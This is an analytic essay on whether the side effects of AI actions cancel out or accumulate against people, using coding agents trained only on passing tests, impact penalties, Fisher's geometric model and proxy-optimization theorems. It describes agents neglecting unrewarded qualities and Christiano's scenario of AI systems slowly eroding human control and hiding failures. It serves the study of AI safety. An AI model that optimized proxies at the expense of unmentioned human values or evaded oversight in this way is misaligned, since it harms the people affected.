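# Whether the Unsteered Side Effects of AI Actions Drift Randomly or Accumulate Against Human Interests

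## What the question asks and how drift differs from accumulation

When an AI system acts, it changes things besides the one its developers or users want changed. A cleaning robot shifts the furniture, and a program that writes software leaves code that other people have to read. Researchers call these changes side effects. Over many actions, side effects might roughly cancel, like noise, or they might build up in directions that harm people.

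A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits files and runs commands on its own. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scoring rule, under which a patch (a proposed change to the code) scores 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. How easily a person could read the patch does not affect the score.

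*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains the consequence for learning. Its agents make 16 attempts at each task, and the credit for each attempt is its score minus the group's average score. If 8 pass, each passing attempt gets +0.5 and each failing one gets −0.5. A focused repair and a sprawling one get the same credit as long as both pass.

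Suppose a company now sends this agent to work on the same codebase a hundred times, and we want to know how the code's readability changes. In one relevant experiment, Dong and colleagues trained one agent on tests alone and another with an added grader that shifted credit towards better-made patches. A separate AI model then scored both agents' work on a five-point scale covering, among other things, needless changes and consistency with the surrounding code. The tests-only agent averaged 3.70 and the other 4.03, so rewarding quality probably improves it. The scores compare two trained agents with each other, so they don't show that training on tests alone lowered quality. The tests-only agent had by then also become worse at passing tests, which may explain part of the gap.

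### Targets, side effects and baselines

A *target* is what developers train a system, or users instruct it, to achieve, which here is a patch that passes the tests. A *side effect* is a change that the system's actions cause but that isn't specified in the target. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the distinction with two examples. An agent crossing a room may break a vase that it could have walked around, which is a side effect. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs come with the target.

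A side effect is *unsteered* if neither the system's objective nor that of anyone correcting it favors more or less of it. In the example, readability is unsteered as long as code earns no credit for being readable and no reviewer sends back tangled patches. The easiest way to pass the tests might still be to write messy code. The definition has to allow for that, because otherwise the wording alone would decide whether unsteered side effects drift or accumulate.

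*Slack* is capacity that nobody is currently using, so an action can draw on it without taking anything from another purpose. For example, the same tangled patch can be harmless when its reviewer has a free afternoon but delay other work when the reviewer has a full queue.

The last term is the *baseline*, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Without one, we can't say whether a side effect is positive or negative. Krakovna and colleagues compare several baselines. The starting state, the world before the agent began, is misleading when things change by themselves. In their toy sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state learns to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would count as a change. An inaction baseline avoids this by using the world as it would have been if the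 agent had done nothing from the outset. A stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Inaction is not always a neutral baseline either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash, so almost any driving counts as a benefit by comparison. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), using the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world already suits people, while using inaction assumes that processes outside the agent will make it suit them.

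In the codebase example, the choice of baseline can determine whether the agent did harm or good. Suppose readability falls 10 points over the agent's hundred tasks, but would have fallen 15 under the programmers it replaced. The code is then less readable than it was at the start, but 5 points more readable than the programmers would have left it. Either comparison may be right for some purpose, but nobody can check a claim of harm or good without knowing which one it uses.

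### Two views of indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observes that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent pursuing it may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its target. Both sides of the dispute can start from this observation.

On the drift view, this indifference is mildly reassuring. If nothing pushes readability up or down, it should rise about as often as it falls, and the gains and losses should offset each other over many tasks. On this view, serious danger would require a harmful aim. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on AI systems with harmful goals, similarly holds that a system that aims for the wrong states of the world is much more dangerous than one that does "incidental or accidental damage". This comparison leaves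 open whether the incidental damage cancels out.

On the accumulation view, effects that nobody aims at still tend to go against human interests. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because the status quo may already reflect human preferences. Another argument is that once spare resources run out, pursuing a target uses up time, space and money that other purposes need. Both arguments attribute the tendency to the world in which the agent acts rather than to its objective, so pointing out that the agent has no interest in readability does not answer them.

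### Sign, growth and who pays

People who argue about side effects often treat three questions as one. The first is whether the effects, on average, make things better or worse than the baseline. The second is how the total changes as the number of actions rises. The third is whether the effects fall on the user, third parties or people who come later.

Side effects can be harmful overall without growing. An agent might add an awkward layer to a codebase on its first task and then work within it for the next 99 without making anything worse, so the total harm stays flat after the first task. Side effects can also grow without being harmful or beneficial on average, if some codebases get steadily better and others steadily worse.

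An average also doesn't show who is harmed. A user who asks for a feature may get one that works, while the colleague who reviews the patch and the maintainer who has to alter it three years later must deal with tangled code. Dong and colleagues say that differences between passing patches matter in review, rework and maintenance. A change worth +1 to the user and −1 to the maintainer averages zero, so a study that only summed the effects would classify it as drift. Economists call a cost or benefit an *externality* when it falls on someone who is not party to the action and the price does not reflect it. Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and write that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

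### The arithmetic of lean and spread

*Drift* is change whose steps have no preferred direction, so the average stays near zero while the spread grows. *Accumulation* is change whose steps tend to go one way, so the average shifts that way too, by an amount that is easy to miss after one action but large after ten thousand.

In this model, each task changes readability by a random amount with mean μ (the lean) and standard deviation σ (the spread), independently of the other tasks. After n tasks, the average total change is nμ. Its standard deviation is σ√n, because the variances of independent steps add up to nσ². The total lean therefore grows in proportion to n, while the spread grows only in proportion to √n. The table uses σ = 1, μ = −0.1 and normally distributed steps.

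| Tasks | Average total under drift | Average total with a lean of −0.1 | Spread of the total, either case | Chance that the leaning total is below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 84% |
| 400 | 0 | −40 | 20 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 100 | over 99.99% |

After one task, the leaning agent looks like a coin toss. After 100 tasks, its accumulated lean equals the random spread, and after 10,000 it is ten times the spread. The two are equal when n|μ| = σ√n, or n = (σ/μ)². Reducing the lean from 0.1 to 0.01 delays this crossover from 100 tasks to 10,000 but does not prevent it. A firm that ran a million tasks a month would pass both thresholds on the first day.

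Drift can also do harm. With no lean, about half of all codebases end up below the baseline, and the typical distance from it keeps growing. A symmetric random walk on a line eventually reaches any level, so if there is a level at which a codebase becomes unworkable and its owners abandon it, drift will eventually get there too.

All of this assumes nobody intervenes. Suppose programmers repair a tenth of the accumulated gap before each new task. The leaning total then settles, on average, at −1, where each repair restores the 0.1 that the next task takes away. Readability now counts as steered, and programmers spend working hours keeping it from declining further.

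Whether the effects are independent matters as much as whether they lean in one direction on average. If effects share a cause, the part they have in common does not average out, however many there are. If each effect has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average approaches ρσ² rather than zero as the number of effects grows.

Language models share causes of error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. If their biases on individual items were independent, averaging across the models should have shrunk those biases by a factor of 3.87, the square root of 15. The actual factor was 1.00, meaning they didn't shrink. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. These are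 mistakes in answers, not side effects, but agents built on similar models could plausibly share coding tendencies as well.

A shared cause makes the total vary more, but can push it either way. With a correlation of only 0.01 between steps, the spread after 10,000 tasks is about 1,005 instead of 100, as large as the −1,000 that the lean produces. The crossover rule therefore holds only for independent steps. A long decline among agents built on one model could come from a lean against people or from an unlucky tendency the agents share. Telling the two apart would take similar declines among unrelated models.

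Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply a similar split to the mistakes of AI models. They write error as bias² + variance, where bias is the consistent part and variance is the part that changes from one run to the next. To estimate both, they generally ran each question or task at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. If each of n independent steps had the same constant lean, the reverse would tend to happen, because squared bias would grow with n² and variance only with n. The errors therefore look more like drift. But the measure is distance from a target, such as the correct option or a full set of passed tests, so it misses any effects the target doesn't cover. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate where developers have specified the objective poorly. They also note that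 variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and that actions in the world often can't be undone.

### What would count as evidence

A study supporting accumulation would have to show that outcomes fall on the harmful side of a stated baseline more often than chance would predict, and that the gap widens as actions continue. A study supporting drift would have to show that gains and losses nearly balance, and that individual cases spread further apart over time. It would also have to be large enough to detect an imbalance if there were one.

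A sign test is the simplest way to check whether side effects tend in one direction. If they don't, each independent case is as likely to end above the baseline as below it, ignoring ties, so 15 or more of 20 cases would end below it by chance only about one time in fifty. Twenty measurements of one codebase are not independent, so they count as closer to one case than to 20.

The required sample size is harder to meet. The average of n independent tasks has a standard error of σ/√n, which is 0.22 for 20 tasks in the example above. That is too few tasks to distinguish a lean of −0.1 from zero or from +0.1. A four-in-five chance of detecting that lean at the usual 5% significance level requires nearly 800 tasks. A small study that finds no lean is therefore weak support for drift, because it may have missed a lean that dominates over many tasks.

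Testing whether harm grows requires repeated measurement, since a single before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish a one-off drop from a steady decline. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), for example, had agents extend their own code over successive rounds, scored its quality after each round, and compared it with human-written repositories.

The design must also have been capable of finding a benefit, and some measures are not. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues calculates how much harder each possible state of the environment has become to reach than under the baseline, counts any improvement as zero, and averages the results. An agent that permanently locks a door scores above zero, but one that opens a locked door gets zero, the lowest possible score. This makes sense for a penalty, which is what they were designing, but researchers who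 used the same measure in a survey could find only harm or no effect. Researchers can introduce the same fault less visibly by choosing what to measure from a list of things that might go wrong.

Often nobody has measured the side effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality dimension beyond the one the technique targeted. In the other 558, the effects on other dimensions are unknown, and recording them as zero would count missing data as evidence for drift.

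## Whether undirected changes to a human-made world are harmful on average

The argument that undirected changes are neutral on average relies on not knowing their effects. If a coding agent fixes a payment bug and also reorders some unrelated functions, someone who knew only this would seem to have no more reason to expect harm than benefit from the reordering.

Philosophers developed this reasoning to answer a different worry, that nobody can judge actions by their consequences because most consequences are unforeseeable. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* recounts a story that the philosopher James Lenman used in 2000 to press this worry. Around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If kind acts can have such results, and cruel ones can prevent them, it is hard to see how anyone could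 know which acts do more good than harm.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replies that such possibilities come in pairs. Helping an old woman across the road might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do so just as easily. If the two stories are equally likely, they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Greaves thinks one act will probably still turn out much better than the other, because the sum of many independent effects usually ends up far from zero, but we can't tell which act that will be. The drift view applies this reasoning to side effects.

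### How to divide up the possibilities

Greaves's reply requires a principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Lenman rejects the principle. Its best-known difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves gives the example of a book about to come off a shelf. The probability that the book is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one divided by the number of colors if the options are the individual colors.

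Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle fails but thinks we still need some version of it. We use one when we give heads and tails even odds on a coin we know nothing about, and statisticians use one when they start analyzing a medical trial without favoring any result. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly holds that the principle has no independent defense but that practical reasoning would collapse without it.

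The probability that a side effect is harmful depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. If the options for the reordered file are "better" and "worse", each has a probability of one half. If the options are all the possible orders of its functions, and only a few are as easy to follow as the present one, nearly all the probability goes to "worse". Both calculations treat the agent as indifferent, but the second also uses the fact that a file has many more confusing arrangements than clear ones.

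Greaves limits the symmetry argument in a way that allows for such facts. It applies only where every story about an action's effects has an equally plausible mirror image. Giving away bednets against malaria, for instance, saves children's lives and so changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad, but they don't mirror each other, and the fact that neither side is conclusive doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's article, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

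Repetition also weakens the symmetry. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even though we can't foresee most of a single act's effects. A coding agent that handles thousands of similar tasks follows such a pattern.

The mirror-image argument is most convincing for remote effects, because helping the woman and walking past her both change the distant future unpredictably. It is much less convincing for the file, where leaving the functions alone keeps an arrangement that somebody chose. Shiller gives a reason to care mostly about the nearer effects. If history contains enough truly random events, an act's influence on the broad shape of the far future would fade quickly, just as putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the odds of drawing it after a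 fair shuffle.

### Disturbing what people have arranged

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because the status quo may already suit people. They also write that "a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good".

These two claims differ from each other and from the claim that most side effects are harmful. Suppose nine in ten changes to a codebase improve it by 1 point each, and the tenth corrupts the customer database, a loss of 20 points. Most changes help, but the average is a loss of 1.1 points per change. A study that only counted good and bad cases would wrongly find a net benefit. Amodei and colleagues present both claims as reasonable expectations and don't measure either.

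Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. If people have arranged a room to suit themselves, the room contains evidence about what they want. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time, and most careless routes would have broken the vase. Since it is still intact, she probably cares about it.

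The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works backwards from the present state. It describes a state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and describes Alice's preferences by a weight on each feature. For any set of weights, it considers all the ways Alice might have acted up to now and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the present state. It assumes that she nearly always takes the better action when the difference is large and acts almost at random when it is small. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that maximize

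p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ),

where s₀ is the present state and the sum runs over possible pasts. The robot then acts on a combination of these inferred weights and its instructions. In the vase room, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase.

The algorithm can also identify a side effect that people want. In another test, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten time steps. There were two batteries at the start. Now there is one, and the train is still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wants it to run. The robot was told only to go to the door, but it also fetched the remaining battery and put it in the train. Two simpler methods, a penalty on any departure from the present features and the relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues, failed here because they penalize change itself and so treated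 using up a battery as damage. When the train was breakable, the first method had the robot smash it immediately, since a broken train stays where it is.

A third room contained a vase that the method failed to protect. It stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through this one. When Shah and colleagues stopped telling the algorithm where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided the vase. Similarly, a routine in a codebase that handles a rare kind of refund may have survived for years only because nobody had a reason to edit that file, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone values it.

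These experiments show that a robot can use the assumption that people have already arranged the world, but they don't test whether the assumption is true, because the researchers designed the rooms to satisfy it. They also gave the algorithm the relevant features and the rules by which each room changes. Shah and colleagues point out that people can want a state they didn't bring about. For example, we want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of human activity, so the algorithm would not infer that we want it. This is more of a problem for the algorithm than for the argument that undirected changes are harmful, since losing the oxygen would be bad even though people didn't put it there.

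### Fisher's geometric model

A model from evolutionary biology makes the argument exact. In 1930 Ronald Fisher asked how often a random mutation improves an organism that already fits its environment fairly well. Applying his answer to offices and codebases is an analogy, and its usefulness depends on whether the model's assumptions hold there too.

An *unmentioned attribute* is a feature of the world that people value but a system's target leaves out. Suppose a codebase has n of them, such as readability, memory use and agreement with the documentation, and each has a best value. The ideal codebase is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the current one is a distance d away. A side effect moves the codebase by a step of length r in a random direction, and it helps if the codebase ends up closer to the ideal.

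Let a be the part of the step that points towards the ideal. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new squared distance is

d² − 2da + r².

This is smaller than d² only if a is greater than r²/2d. A step exactly sideways has a = 0 and so always makes things worse. With many attributes, almost every random direction is close to sideways, because there is only one way towards the ideal and n − 1 independent ways across. The value of a averages zero and has a standard deviation of r/√n. For large n it is approximately normal, which gives the formula in Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*:

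chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The chance that an undirected change helps falls sharply as the number of attributes increases. With one attribute, a step of 0.6 in a random direction from a distance of 1 helps half the time, since it goes either towards the ideal or away from it. The same step helps 40% of the time with two attributes, 35% with three, and about 0.1% with 100.

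Shorter steps do much better. The table uses 100 attributes, a distance of 1, and a loss equal to the squared distance from the ideal.

| Length of step | Chance that it helps | Average rise in loss, from a starting loss of 1 | Random steps of 0.02 that typically add up to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.04 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.36 | 900 |

Keeping each change tiny gives little protection against harm when an agent makes a thousand of them. A single change as small as the one in the first row is almost as likely to help as to harm, which seems to support the neutral view. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) describes shrinking the step as the only way to even the odds in Fisher's model. But after 100 such steps in independent directions, the codebase has typically moved 0.2, and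 the chance that it is better than at the start has fallen to 16%.

### Loss without a lean

The table's third column matters more for accumulation than its second. Suppose that a codebase takes T random steps, each of length r, and that none of the attributes has a preferred direction. Hwang and colleagues expand the squared distance after several mutations into the original squared distance, terms for each mutation's movement along the line to the ideal, and terms for each pair of mutations, including each mutation paired with itself. Averaged over independent steps without a lean, everything involving a direction vanishes. What remains is

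average loss after T steps = d² + Tr².

The loss in value grows in proportion to the number of steps, even though the changes in each attribute average out to zero. Readability and memory use are each as likely to rise as to fall, but once a codebase is near its best, departures in either direction lower its value.

So both sides of the dispute can be right about the same codebase, because measuring each attribute separately will show drift, while measuring how well the whole codebase serves people will show accumulating harm. In the first row of the table, the average loss from one step is a tenth of its random spread. The ratio is the same for an agent that makes code 0.1 points less readable per task on average, with a spread of 1, although in the table no attribute changes in either direction on average.

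The result depends on curvature, meaning that a step in the wrong direction loses more value than the opposite step gains. It holds however far the codebase is from ideal, because Tr² is the same at every distance. If value rose in a straight line with each attribute, undirected steps would leave the average value unchanged. If steps in the right direction gained more than equal steps in the wrong direction lost, random change would help on average. Many things people value have diminishing returns or a best level in the middle, such as the temperature of a room or the number of comments in a program.

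Fisher's assumption that a change affects many attributes is also open to doubt, since editing an error message may affect only that message. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) studies a version of Fisher's model without that assumption. By its formula, if mutations were no larger than the largest one that could help, the chance of improvement would be about 15% with 100 dimensions and still about 8% with a million. The paper argues that these chances are unrealistically high for living things and that real mutations are therefore larger.

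For side effects, the distinction affects how often harm occurs but not the average amount of harm. Suppose 100 attributes are each 0.1 away from ideal, and a change moves one of them by 0.1. Half the time, the attribute reaches its ideal and the loss falls by 0.01. The other half of the time, the attribute's error doubles and the loss rises by 0.03. On average, the loss rises by 0.01, which is again r².

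### Random changes to real programs

*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to directly testing whether undirected changes are harmful on average. The researchers randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs totaling more than 150,000 lines. On average, 36.8% of the changes left the test results the same, and the figure was 21.2% for the most fragile program. Software is therefore less brittle than people often suppose, but most random changes still altered its behavior on the tests.

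This measure has little room to show a benefit, because a program that already passes its tests can't do better on them. In a second experiment that allowed for improvement, Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants that passed the existing tests. They then ran a held-back test that exposed the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant had fixed it by accident. So random changes sometimes help, but people benefit only if someone finds the helpful variant among thousands and keeps it.

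Passing the tests is also the usual target of a coding agent. The 36.8% of variants that still passed did not harm that target, but their side effects could have been good or bad. Schulte and colleagues note that variants with unchanged test results may differ in speed and memory use.

An AI agent doesn't edit at random. A language model trained on human-written code has learned what such code usually looks like, and even its needless edits probably reflect some of that. In the geometric model, a small helpful tendency is enough to cancel the average harm. For steps of 0.2 from a distance of 1, the steps would need to move towards the ideal by an average of only a tenth of their length. For steps of 0.02, a hundredth would be enough. A harmful tendency of the same size would double the average harm. The geometry gives a reason to expect harm when we know nothing else about an agent, but a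 modest habit in either direction can have a larger effect, and finding out whether an agent has such a habit requires measurement.

### When the status quo is poor

The obvious objection to Amodei and colleagues is that much of the world is badly arranged. Codebases, for example, contain hurried workarounds that nobody would choose again. Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue in *The Reversal Test* that people also tend to overrate the existing state of things because it exists. In one study they cite, researchers asked two groups of California electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

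Bostrom and Ord's remedy is to ask anyone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If both seem bad, that person needs to explain why the present value happens to be best. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord argue that few of the values a quantity could take are local optima, so it would be surprising if the actual value were one.

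This is a good argument against assuming that the present state is ideal, but the geometric model doesn't rely on that assumption. A random step is less likely to hurt a codebase that is further from the ideal, but it is never more likely to help than to hurt. A step of 0.2 helps 16% of the time from a distance of 1, 31% from a distance of 2 and 46% from a distance of 10. The reversal test is about changing one quantity in a chosen direction. Raising a quantity that is too low may well be an improvement, but an unsteered side effect is as likely to lower it as to raise it, and may disturb many other quantities too.

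A poor starting point makes larger improvements available. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared flu viruses grown with and without the drug oseltamivir, which moves the virus further from its optimum. Among beneficial mutations, the average advantage was 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it, and the largest was 0.288 compared with 0.117. Such mutations can spread because the viruses that carry them outbreed the rest. Accidental improvements to a codebase have no similar way to spread unless somebody notices them.

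Random changes can be good on average when something is already close to worthless, because they can hardly make it worse. If a program crashes whenever anyone opens it, most edits will leave it crashing and a few will fix it. In other cases, side effects are harmful on average even when the current state is poor, as long as a step away from the ideal does more harm than an equal step toward it does good. The stronger claim that nearly all side effects are harmful holds only when the changes are large relative to the distance from the ideal.

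That distance is usually unknown, which *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* gives as a reason Fisher's approach has had limited practical use. Nobody can look up d for a codebase or a city, so the model can't predict how often side effects there will be harmful. The electricity study also suggests caution about surveys. Most customers in either group would probably have called a move to the other group's service a loss, so asking people whether they preferred things before an AI system changed them could find harm whichever way the change went.

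### Whose arrangement it is

A status quo also suits some people better than others. A file's layout may seem natural to the programmers who wrote it but baffling to a newcomer. Shah and colleagues suggest that future versions of their algorithm could treat an environment as the work of several people with different goals. Even then, the environment would mostly reveal the preferences of those who had the power to shape it.

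Each person in the geometric model can have their own ideal. Suppose the present codebase is 1 away from the veteran's ideal and 10 away from the newcomer's. A random step of 0.2 helps the veteran 16% of the time and the newcomer 46% of the time. People should therefore notice more harm if the present arrangement serves them well than if it serves them badly, and may be more inclined to see side effects as a danger.

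If the newcomer and the veteran both have quadratic losses, the average loss still rises by 0.04 for each of them. That is 0.04% of the newcomer's starting loss of 100 and 4% of the veteran's starting loss of 1. Despite the objection, then, the changes harm each of them on average. But there is no single human interest against which side effects accumulate, since a change that removes a layout the veteran knows may give the newcomer a clearer one.

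### Repair

People also undo damage and keep lucky improvements, but the larger the changes, the more of the damage they must undo to reverse the average. With 100 attributes and a distance of 1, gains and losses from single steps of 0.02 nearly balance, so people who keep every gain need to undo only about 22% of the damage. For steps of 0.2, they need to undo about 92%. Because 100 of the small steps typically add up to one step of 0.2, people need to undo a much smaller share of the damage if they check after every step than if they check after a hundred and must accept or reject the whole batch.

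Steady repair limits this loss, just as it does when the steps tend in one direction. If a codebase starts at its ideal and takes 100 steps of 0.2, the average loss reaches 4 without repair, but levels off at about 0.21 if programmers reduce every error by a tenth before each new step. The loss therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps only for attributes that nobody maintains.

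But programmers can only correct what they notice. If they watch 90 of the 100 attributes, the combined loss from those 90 settles at about 0.19, while the combined loss from the other ten reaches 0.4 after 100 steps and keeps rising. At that point, the ten unwatched attributes account for about two-thirds of the harm. Watching them too would take more of the programmers' time, which they may need for other work.

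## Whether pursuing a target takes resources from everything else

Another argument for accumulation, which doesn't depend on randomness, is that pursuing a target takes resources from everything else. Suppose a company gives a coding agent a fixed number of hours and scores it only on the tests it passes. Choosing clearer names takes time the agent could spend passing more tests, so an agent that maximizes its score will stop tidying the code, and the code will become less readable.

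### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives an informal version of the argument in *What failure looks like*, an essay whose first part describes a slow loss of human control. A system that tries to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many approaches and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can quickly measure whether her victory would help create the society he wants.

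Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society increasingly gets what it can measure. Police forces, for example, would reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and intimidating people who complain. People would correct such problems until the corrections became too complicated for human reasoning, and would then hand that job to systems that also pursue measurable goals.

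In this story people get richer for a while but lose influence over where society is going. Everyone's wealth can grow at once, but shares of influence always add up to 100%, so a larger share for AI systems means a smaller one for people. The claim that making code pass tests competes with making it readable doesn't follow from arithmetic in this way, so it needs evidence.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this story doesn't fit what economists know about agency, the relationship between someone who wants a job done and the agent they pay to do it. Agents who know more than their employers can collect extra pay or deliver less than the employer wanted. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI systems doubled what people get, the losses might double too, and people would still come out ahead. Economic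 models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and Hanson says the losses in these models are typically modest. He gives the example of a 12-year-old monarch who needs advisers and would not obviously do worse if the candidates were cleverer.

The monarch's safety depends partly on being able to dismiss a bad adviser. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gives reasons why a society might not be able to do the same with AI systems. A firm that gave up its systems would fall behind its competitors, and people who profit from them would lobby against restrictions. The measured results would look good, so the case for change would be unclear. Institutions might also come to depend on the systems. Without some such obstacle, Hanson's expectation seems more natural.

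*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by the forum user Grue_Slinky, describes a historical precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for a large class of optimization problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. This precedent is reassuring about absurd plans that somebody reads before acting on them, but less so about a system that acts before anyone reads its plan, or one whose plan doesn't show what it sacrifices.

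Tobias Baumann points out in a comment on the essay that organizations also pursued measurable goals long before AI. Christiano replies that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favors measurable goals, but he agrees that AI doesn't have to work this way. A dispute over policing concerns what AI should be compared with. Clarke cites biased crime-prediction algorithms as a case where a target leaves out fairness. Rohin Shah asks whether people would prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias, and Clarke accepts that the algorithm could sometimes be the better choice.

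### A world with limited capacity

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the competition argument. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People's utility U and a cost function C both rise whenever any attribute rises, and a state is feasible only if its cost is zero or less. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The designers give the system a proxy objective that rises with each attribute it covers but leaves out at least one, and the attributes it leaves out are called unmentioned attributes.

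Competition for resources comes from the cost function. If cost rises with every attribute, everything people value draws on a shared capacity, so having less of one thing always frees capacity for another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. When the system optimizes a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also eventually leaves people worse off.

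Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. Suppose the system has reached the highest possible proxy score while one of these attributes, diversity, is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly wouldn't change the proxy score, but it would free resources, because every attribute takes more resources to maintain at a higher level. The system could use those resources to get a little more revenue, which would raise the proxy score. So the original score wasn't the highest possible, and the same reasoning applies to any other omitted attribute above its minimum.

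The proof requires a system that pursues its proxy to the very end, but it doesn't require hostility or chance. It doesn't show how long reaching that end takes or that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state could even be the best one available.

A second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy causes harm. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of affordable states at least as good as u, ignoring the floors, is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough move in any direction must lead to a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. Then, for any u and any incomplete proxy, optimization eventually pushes utility down to u or lower, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Under some further technical assumptions, compactness holds when the utility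 each attribute adds per unit of capacity keeps shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows.

### Whether people end up worse off than they started

The proviso about floors matters. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the second theorem says what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. In Neth's example there are two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and together they must satisfy

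2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Value is x + y, but the system's target is x alone.

To get as much x as possible, the system reduces y to zero. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and value are both about 4.25. With the same target and final state, value has fallen from 6 if the world started at (3, 3), but risen from 4 if it started at (2, 2).

The side effect is negative from both starting points, because y falls by 3 in one case and by 2 in the other, but the gain in x makes up for the loss in only one case. So even where everything competes for resources, the model predicts the direction of the side effects but not whether people are better or worse off overall.

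Neth proposes two conditions that settle this. The first, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one attribute that the target doesn't mention above its floor. When it holds, the system can't reach a best state by pursuing its target to the end. Minimal Balance holds in the example, where the best state has x and y both at about 3.32 and a value of 6.64. The value of the system's final state is about 2.4 lower, whatever the starting point.

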